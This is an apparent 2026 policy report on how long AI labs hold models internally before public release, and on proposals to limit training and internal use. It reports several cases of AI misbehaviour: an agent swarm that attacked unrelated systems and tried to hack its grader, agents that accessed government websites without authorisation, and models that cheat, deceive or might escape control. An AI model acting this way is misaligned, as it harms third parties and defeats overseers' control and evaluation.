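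Americans and their allies use much of the same software, so a flaw that a European engineer reports can lead to a patch for everyone. Excluding foreign partners means fewer flaws get fixed during the delay. That could be justified if they were much more likely to leak the model, but the known leak came through one of Anthropic's own contractors.

RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for giving vetted experts earlier or fuller access, but objects that companies and officials set the tiers without published criteria or a way to appeal. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models for evaluation, but under published law, whereas the threshold in the American order is classified. RUSI expects unexplained exclusions to push other countries towards building their own models or adopting Chinese open-weight ones. If that happened, American officials would have less influence over who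 could use a dangerous model.

The choice of partners also affects competition. RUSI points out that trusted-partner status may be commercially valuable, and that early government access can help a laboratory win public contracts. Without a common standard, each company negotiates with the government alone, and a company that officials have already labelled a security risk has little power to refuse.

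Officials may have conflicting interests too. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The agency's director also decides which models the June order covers. An agency that exploits software flaws in its own operations has some reason to leave them unpatched, and to prefer that defenders in other countries wait for access to the models.

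### Misuse over months and over years

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Project post, warns against a wide gap between internal and public capabilities but accepts part of the case for delay. It divides the effects of delay on misuse by people into three periods.

In the near term, delaying the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse is probably good, because fewer people can use them to cause harm and defenders have time to prepare. The author does not think Mythos had reached that level. Epoch AI expected wide availability of such capabilities to force organisations to patch much faster or suffer many more successful attacks. These judgements are compatible, because the author was considering the risk of a global catastrophe, and cyberattacks can do great damage without causing one.

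The author finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years. Regular public releases let people see how others misuse models and let many more defenders help. Companies outside any partner programme made thousands of repairs with Opus 4.7, which supports the second point.

Later still, the author thinks delay will probably be harmful. If the worst dangers come from new technologies that superintelligent AI invents, fixing particular software today will matter little. How well society has learned to deal with AI in general will matter more, and the author expects public access to help with that. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and it depends on how soon such systems arrive.

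The author also considers a policy of permanently keeping public models well behind the best ones, so that defenders always have a large advantage. This might be the best policy against misuse for some years, but it would be expensive and require unusual discipline. If it broke down, the public would suddenly get much more capable models without having had time to adapt. A gap large enough for such a jump already existed in the spring of 2026. In the security firm Irregular's test of complete cyberattacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. Fable 5's safeguards kept most customers from using the extra ability.

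### Biological risk

The author suggests that biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but that refusing dangerous requests hinders biological defenders less than cyber defenders. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but developing a vaccine, testing it and giving it to millions of people takes months at best, so a short head start would do little to protect the public from a new pathogen.

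Refusals work badly in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for the same thing. A request to find flaws in a piece of code could come from its owner or from a thief, and a model that refuses it blocks the owner as well as the thief. In biology, by contrast, very few people have a legitimate need for help making a virus more contagious, and a company can check their credentials.

For biological risks, it makes sense to delay release until the safeguards work, after which most of the public can have the model. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the company builds and tests those safeguards. This approach works only if the company runs the model itself, because people who download the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The American review process considers only hacking ability, so it doesn't address biological risks.

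### Which delays the argument supports

The strongest case is for releasing a model only to a large, international group of defenders for two to four months when it is much better at hacking than any model on sale. Writing a patch for a serious flaw and getting users to install it takes roughly two months. Four months would allow time to patch flaws found in the first two, although many open-source maintainers would still be behind. After that, paying for more maintainers would probably achieve more than waiting longer.

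The 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 was too short to give defenders an adequate head start. It was slightly shorter than the average time to patch a serious bug, and only about 20 partners had access during it. The hold also gave officials time for more tests, which is a separate benefit. Withholding Terra gave defenders no head start because a model about as good was already on sale.

The June directive against Anthropic worked against the defenders' head start, because organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair software went without it for at least two weeks. If the government was worried about the safeguards on Fable 5, it could have restricted only that model and let Anthropic's vetted partners keep using Mythos 5.

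A delay meant to help defenders should end when attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, whether from a rival company or as an open-weight download. After that, holding the first model back mostly hurts the defenders who still can't use it. Executive Order 14409 contains no such condition.

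## The case for limiting training and internal use instead

A hold on sales gives defenders time to repair software, but it does not change what a model does inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that internal deployment might put a misaligned system to work on its developer's own research, or let a few people gain great power without anyone outside noticing. A check before public release would come too late to prevent either.

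Some people who build frontier models now want limits on training and internal use, which would apply before the release stage. If such limits slow training, the internal frontier advances more slowly, and the public frontier slows by the same amount after the usual delay between internal use and release. The gap between the two stays the same in months but shrinks in capability, whereas a longer hold on release widens it by both measures.

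### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mainly wanted compulsory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted to strengthen the executive order signed eight days earlier, which made testing voluntary and covered only hacking. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

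By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports his claim of a speed-up, at least for his own company. The figure for all developers was lower, at 1.4 times.

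His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

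That forecast is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation. But the incident is good evidence for limits that apply before release. The agents were working for OpenAI, not for a customer, so no rule about release would have stopped them.

Amodei saw little point in a pause when campaigners proposed one in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study during the extra months. Current models sometimes cheat and deceive, and researchers can experiment on them. He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, as long as companies spend the time on alignment.

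He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its models and training processes, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others.

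Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the proposals (Parekh, 2026).

### The November proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for a federal law. Amodei still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wanted the law to slow the companies without halting them.

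As Parekh summarises it, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks every time they started training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private testers would run compulsory tests, and could block internal training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks. The law would also set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond one until its safety and security had improved to match.

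The newest proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

How much this would slow a laboratory depends on how often it trains new models and how much better each one is at research. Suppose it finishes a frontier model every 90 days, and each one makes research 10% faster than the one before. A 90-day wait before internal use would keep researchers always one model behind, making research about 9% slower. With a 60-day wait, they would lack the newest model two-thirds of the time, and research would be about 6% slower. The slowdown would be larger if new models brought larger gains, which is what supporters of the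 limit want. It would be mild while AI only assists with research and much more severe if one model could transform it.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as arguing that states should be free to set stricter rules than this law in most areas, and that a company that complies with it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts Amodei's larger premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He also thinks that a company that races to the front to set a good example encourages others to race too.

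### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it from the start. Under the assumptions above, the wait slows research by only about 1.4%, perhaps less, since a new model needs some testing before anyone relies on it. The recommended wait was 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's shorter one to pressure from competition and investors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

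The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic is also keeping new frontier models off general sale until it has better misuse classifiers, and has postponed the full internal deployment of one model.

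At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. The real loss is probably smaller, because researchers can keep improving existing models with reinforcement learning while pretraining waits. Amodei nevertheless called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards by late November, and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capability leads. These moves may slow the next model more than the 14-day wait does. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

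Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their $83 offer price the previous week, were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading shows little about how investors would react to a six-month delay.

These measures are voluntary, and Anthropic can end them at any time. Karpf (2026) had already objected to the September essay on these grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The November essay partly addresses his objection by proposing a law under which others could block Anthropic's training. Until Congress passes one, the companies decide for themselves how long to wait.

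### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in one respect, by stopping training that was already under way. It had restricted research on its Astra model in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which the company's framework requires safeguards during development.

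OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, for example by getting into government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. During the pause it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

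The pause lasted 11 days, two days less than the government's hold on GPT-5.6. It shows that a company can stop frontier training at short notice and start again. The August restriction was less effective at slowing research, because staff moved other projects onto most of the idle chips. A government that wanted to slow a laboratory would therefore need to limit all its frontier training rather than one model.

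OpenAI wants developers to write safety documentation before they continue reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration for now, because new abilities appear unpredictably as models grow more capable.

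### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the whole industry to agree on limits. In July he signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

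In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, he proposed a way to measure where such limits should fall. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers can test it on *N* pieces of text that it has not seen before and calculate its average loss,

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Better predictions mean lower perplexity.

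Developers would promise not to go below an agreed level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, noted that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Pachocki did publish OpenAI's own scores for the first time, although competitors can now see how far the company has got. The scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these figures must be its logarithm.

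A limit of this kind would apply before customers or staff could use a finished model. It also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. A developer could stay within a fixed amount of computing power and still build a much better model. A METR employee made this point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

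But the measure covers only pretraining. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but by OpenAI's figures it predicted text little better. The gain in capability came mostly from reinforcement learning and the move to reasoning models. If the industry had agreed in 2023 not to go much beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have made nearly all of that progress without breaking the agreement.

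Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each developer splits text into pieces differently and trains on different data. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested its models on only a small amount of unseen text. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the scores are still useful for following one company's models over time. A workable limit would probably have to combine perplexity with tests of what finished models can do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) quotes Pachocki proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

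### What existing laws cover

Laws in Europe, California and New York already cover some internal use. Kwon and Casper examined them as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps.

One problem is that it is unclear which systems the laws cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use, but neither defines important terms such as "extensively". The EU's AI Act appears to apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use. But it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so a model that helps write the next model's training code could be hard to classify.

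The laws also require assessments at fixed points, while internal models can change constantly. A company that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable for customers, but it can retrain an internal version every week and connect it to new systems. Under the European rules, the developer decides whether a change is large enough to require another assessment.

The last gap is that regulators depend on companies to tell them which internal models exist. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit their plans to the regulator before starting.

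| Law | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Report serious incidents | Keep a general safety and security framework; report serious incidents | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and submit a detailed report on it |
| California SB 53 | Review the company's safety framework every year; no assessment of each run | Send the state a confidential risk summary every quarter | Publish a report with an assessment of catastrophic risk |
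| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California |

The two state laws differ in details that matter for internal use. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident and protects certain employees who report dangers. New York gives them 72 hours and requires developers to register, but Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in its law. That omission could matter more than the shorter deadline, because an employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator about an internal model.

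All three laws impose their heaviest requirements when a company releases a model. The European rules presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. A company that trained such a model but never released it would avoid the most detailed reports. A federal proposal from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would restrict internal use even less, because regulators could enforce it only after release. Amodei's outline would require a risk assessment at the start of training and again at the start of internal use, which is much closer to what Kwon and Casper's analysis suggests is missing.

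### Releasing a model before using it for research

*Beware delaying public deployment* mentions a stricter idea in its notes. Once a model can fully or almost fully automate AI research, its developer would have to release it to the public before using it for that research. Outsiders would then see every such model before it helped to build a successor. The developer could still use the model for less sensitive work before releasing it.

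If this rule had applied to Claude Mythos, Anthropic would have had to choose between selling the model in February, before it had adequate safeguards, and keeping its researchers from using it for the three and a half months until Fable 5 went on sale. Mythos was probably not capable enough for the rule to cover it, but the developer of the first model that is will face the same choice, with more serious consequences.

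An early release would also end defenders' head start, since attackers could buy the model the same day, and it would speed up rivals' research sooner.

Under this rule, the company would also lose a day of research with its best model for each day of safety testing before release. Managers would have a strong reason to test less. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it lasts for a fixed time whether or not the model is on sale, but the public learns nothing from it.

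The rule would make government holds on release much more powerful, because officials could restrict research just by withholding approval for a release. If it had covered GPT-5.6, the 13-day hold would have kept OpenAI's researchers from using the model to improve its successors, and internal progress would have slowed along with public progress.

The rule would also need a careful definition of release. If a company could comply by selling a version with the research ability blocked, outsiders would never see the ability the rule is about. If the rule didn't allow that, the company would have to give every rival a complete automated researcher.

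The author adds that some models might be too dangerous even to train, because they could escape or persuade people to deploy them. Only a limit on training would help with such models, regardless of whether release or internal use came first.

Internal use has a safety benefit that the rule would reduce. OpenAI found new kinds of failure when it let staff use a model for long tasks, and those failures might have done more harm if millions of customers had been using it. The author accepts some of this argument but would rather a company began with lower-stakes work than with AI research. That seems right for a model close to full automation. For the models of late 2026, which still need people to direct most of the work, a waiting period would be less burdensome and could achieve much of the same effect.

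### Checking what happens inside a laboratory

The most common practical objection to limits on internal use is that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was obeying them. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but when a researcher uses a banned model to help with an experiment, the only evidence is in the company's own records.

The main answer to this is embedded evaluators, who under Amodei's plan would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and study both its training methods and its finished models. Laboratories agreed to develop common safety standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says has recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

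METR's work at Anthropic shows some of what such evaluators can find out. METR estimated the company's speed-up from the inside. It also reviewed Anthropic's risk report and found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. In the autumn Anthropic said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin reported.

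So a small outside team can reach its own view on the most important question here. But Anthropic's redactions make that view hard for others to check, and METR had access only because Anthropic agreed to it. An inspector enforcing a law would need access that the company could not refuse and the right to give the regulator unredacted evidence.

A limit on when training can start is easier to verify than a limit on what a model is used for internally. A frontier pretraining run occupies a very large number of chips for weeks, so an evaluator with access to the company's records would almost certainly notice one that started in November instead of January. The evaluator would find it much harder to establish that no one had used a new model to suggest an improvement to its successor during a two-week wait, because checking the usage logs would mean judging the purpose of each request.

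### Telling research from other work

A rule based on the purpose of research is hard to apply, even for a company that wants to obey it. Anthropic's 14-day wait allows safety research with a new model but forbids research that would make later models more capable. Many experiments serve both purposes. For example, a better way to detect when a model cheats on its training tasks makes the next model safer, but also more useful, because training then rewards real solutions, so two honest managers could disagree about whether to allow the work.

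The European exemption for scientific research raises the same difficulty. The law will cover little internal use if companies can call most of it research, but if regulators read the exemption very narrowly, a laboratory might need to complete an assessment before running ordinary experiments on a new model.

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by tying duties to events, such as the start of a training run or the first use of a model by staff outside the project, rather than to purposes. They could also require a waiting period during which only a named safety team could use a new model, on separate computers with complete logs. That would be simpler to check but more expensive, because employees who write ordinary software or answer customers would also have to wait.

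### Rivals that are not bound

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to another. If American laboratories are only a few months apart, one that delayed training by six weeks each year could fall behind within a few years. Amodei committed Anthropic alone to using outside evaluators, but said that limits on the rate of progress needed the whole industry. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also want the laboratories to agree on capability limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

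A US law could bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-week delay across the American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese laboratories kept their current pace. The United States could keep its lead through one such delay, and perhaps several, but not through one for every new generation of models.

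Amodei replies that the United States can slow Chinese developers in other ways, mainly by tightening export controls, and that its lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts for this purpose. If tighter controls slowed Chinese laboratories as much as a training limit slowed American ones, the lead would stay the same. But export controls take time to work, and the training limit would take effect at once.

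An agreement with China would address the problem more directly, and the two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But compliance would be harder to verify than within one country. American evaluators have only recently begun to work inside American laboratories, with the companies' consent, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its developers' training records soon. A waiting period for research use would be almost impossible to check from abroad, but a limit on very large training runs would probably be easier, since they need big data centres that other governments may be able to detect.

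## How far internal models are ahead of public ones

A limit on release matters more when laboratories' internal models are further ahead of their public ones. In the cases with usable dates, the public waited between about six weeks and four and a half months for a model as good as one a laboratory already had. In several other cases, the public is still waiting for a model as good as the internal one, which in one case helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

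### Cases with known dates

The table shows the time from the earliest date on which outsiders can tell that a laboratory had a model to the date any public model matched it. For models not yet matched, it shows the time up to 5 December 2026.

| Capability | Inside a laboratory by | Public match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 November 2025 | 131 days |
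| Claude Mythos Preview, ordinary work | 24 February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, hacking | 24 February 2026 | No clear match | Open, 284 days |
| OpenAI's unit-distance model | May 2026 | None established | Open, over 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 | Late May 2026 | GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | 15 July 2026 | Probably GPT-6 Astra, by 5 September 2026 | About 7 weeks |
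| Claude research model, Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | None | Open, 15 days |

Only Mythos Preview has a published date of first use by staff. In the other rows, the lag is counted from when a company announced a result, described the model in a report or showed it to officials. Staff may have been using the model for weeks by then, so most of these figures probably understate the lag.

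In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. OpenAI launched GPT-5 less than three weeks later but held the Olympiad model back. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, wrote that the Olympiad model's release was still months away, and that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months inside their companies before release. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that reached the same standard on the same problems. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek's model specialises in proofs and the problems had been public for four months.

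Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that staff used the model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic considered it slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though weaker in some areas. On a test made from Anthropic's real research tasks, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time, 8 percentage points more than Mythos Preview, while the company's human researchers succeeded 85% of the time. Anthropic's best model had therefore closed roughly a quarter of the gap between Mythos Preview and the researchers on this test in about five months.

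A company's statement that it has no plans to release a model is a poor guide to how long the public will wait. Anthropic said in April that it had no plans to release Mythos, but Fable 5 went on sale two months later. GPT-6 Astra probably gave the public a model as capable as Model 2 in early September. Two weeks later, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter Astra's momentum, according to three people cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

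### Mythos Preview from February to June

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company had never done this before, and the reviewers wanted to be confident that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff received the first early version on 24 February, after the review, and the public waited another 105 days for a model of the same class.

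Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and let partners use it only for cybersecurity. The company said it was not selling the model mainly because of its hacking ability. The decision was voluntary, since the company's safety policy did not require it.

Customers got access to Mythos-level capabilities for most kinds of work in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. It runs on the same weights as Mythos 5, which is somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is therefore only about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, which customers could already buy.

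Another classifier covers frontier model development, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. In June, customers got Mythos-level help with ordinary programming, but not with building a rival to Claude. The lag for that work may have ended after 135 days, on 9 July, when OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale. Officials considered GPT-5.6 similar to Mythos in hacking ability, but it may not have been as good at AI research.

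Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei later put the wait for Mythos at four months. A fuller account, 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), reports that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February and opened it to the public once the safeguards were ready. Amodei was replying to a critic who had accused the company of caring only about winning the race to superintelligence, so he had a reason to present the whole wait as a sacrifice for safety.

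### Mathematical results

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with an unreleased research version of Claude. It is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026). Alpöge published it as millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

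OpenAI also announced in September that an advanced model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It is unclear whether customers could use the same model, so the table leaves this case out.

It is hard to tell when a public model has caught up with results like these. Once a proof is published, later models can look it up or learn it in training, so nobody can test whether they would have found it themselves. A fair test needs a new problem of similar difficulty, and mathematicians often learn how difficult a problem is only by solving it. The strongest models now on sale are much better than anything available in May, and some may well match the unit-distance result. The table marks that case as open because nobody has established a match.

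### What people inside the companies say

The strongest claim about the present gap comes from *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. Mills spoke to more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, only some of whom worked there. They said both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

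Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and the companies did not dispute its main point in their replies. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold models back even if doing so hurts the company.

The report is much better evidence that a gap exists than of its size, because "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Employees who want their companies to slow down may emphasise how strong the newest models are. They may also be thinking of what impressed them most, such as the Riemann proof, rather than everyday work. Anthropic's description of Model 2 in August was far more modest. Either the gap grew a lot between July and November or the two descriptions use different standards.

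Amodei disclosed less in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* described the recent speed-up without naming any unreleased model or giving scores. He links to a redacted version of the August risk report, in which Anthropic disclosed Model 2. He also concedes that, in the company's reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

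*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while staff had it before its general release. He said the team had become so productive that it would ship some products at the company's autumn conference instead of in the middle of 2027. Sottiaux has an interest in promoting the model, and his claim concerns products rather than research, but it is specific enough that the company's own launches could soon prove it wrong.

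### The average gap at Anthropic

The gap between internal and public models changes whenever a laboratory finishes or releases a model, so a few famous examples give an incomplete picture. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton tried to calculate the average gap using a chart from METR's report on Anthropic. Brinton compared the company's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the ECI. That is about four months of progress at the recent industry trend of 14 points a year, or two months if models improve twice as fast.

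Brinton compares Anthropic's internal models only with Anthropic's own public ones. The gap between the best internal model and the best public one was smaller if OpenAI was selling a better model than Anthropic for part of that time, and larger if OpenAI or Google had a better internal model. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, though a small team may have had it earlier.

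### Why the known cases mislead

Laboratories publicise their best results and say little about failures. If an internal model attempts a thousand open problems and solves ten, the public hears about the ten. Such results can make the model look further ahead than it is on customers' and researchers' everyday tasks. A skilled mathematician may also have spent weeks guiding the model, and a customer without that help would not get the same results.

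Part of the gap between internal and public capabilities may come from spending rather than from a better model. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) gives the example of a research run that lasts 36 hours and uses 31 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At the highest list prices, the run would cost about $1,250. A customer who uses a $200 monthly plan to its limit gets about 3 million tokens in the same 36 hours. Anyone can pay for longer runs on a public model, but few people do, so a laboratory's best result often comes from spending more than its customers have tried.

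A research model may also be too expensive or too narrow to sell. If a company never turns its Olympiad model into a product, it may be withholding very little that most customers want. Counting that model as months ahead of public ones would exaggerate the gap for ordinary work, even if the gap in pure mathematics is real.

Other evidence suggests that the known cases understate the gap. Outsiders learned about Model 2 only because Anthropic publishes risk reports, and about Mythos Preview because the company wanted partners to use it. They may never learn about a model that a laboratory uses quietly to write training code, since the laboratory doesn't need to announce it and the work produces no famous proof. By late September, about ten weeks after the period covered by the report that disclosed Model 2, Anthropic's internal models had reached "Model 4" on METR's chart. None of the dated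 cases is a Google model, although Google is a leading developer. This is probably due more to what Google discloses than to what models it has.

These biases affect different fields, so they don't cancel out. The famous results probably exaggerate the lead in mathematics, while the missing models make it easy to underestimate the lead in AI research, which matters most for the speed of future progress.

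### What caused the delays

Only the Mythos timeline is detailed enough to divide by cause. The periods below run from first internal use until Fable 5 returned to general sale.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Main reason the public had no model of this class |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 7 April | 42 | Unfinished training and testing |
| 7 April to 9 June | 63 | Company caution while Anthropic built safeguards |
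| 9 to 12 June | 3 | None; Fable 5 was on sale |
| 12 June to 1 July | 19 | Government order |

The government's order accounts for 19 of the 124 days without access, or about 15%. Brinton's calculation gives a similar share. The average gap was 5.4 points with the suspension of Fable 5 included and 4.5 without it, so the order accounts for about 17% of the 5.4 points. For 19 days to raise a seven-month average by 0.9 points, the gap must have been about ten points wider than usual on those days. That is a large increase, so 17% may be somewhat high.

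The government's share of the lag was probably larger for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before the 13-day hold began, so the whole lag was at least six weeks. The hold therefore made up at most about 30% of the lag, and less if outside testers had used the model for months, as one of them reported.

No government order is publicly known to have delayed the Olympiad model, the unit-distance model, Model 2 or the Claude model behind the Riemann proof. The 2026 orders can account for perhaps a sixth of Anthropic's gap between February and September and less than a third of the lag for GPT-5.6. They can't account for public models being months behind internal ones in 2025.

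The division between company caution and unfinished training is less reliable. Anthropic gave staff an early version in February and kept working on the model, but it also studied the model's hacking ability during those six weeks. Building a safeguard can count as caution or as finishing the product. The company's motives may also have been mixed. If Anthropic could consider a September release because a rival had pulled ahead, its release dates depend partly on competition.

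The effect of serving costs is even harder to isolate. Anthropic gave hacking as the main reason for withholding Mythos Preview, so there may have been others. A company short of chips would gain little by admitting it if it could call the delay a safety measure. Costs probably mattered more for the mathematical models, since very long runs use a lot of computing power, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have given cost as a reason for withholding them.

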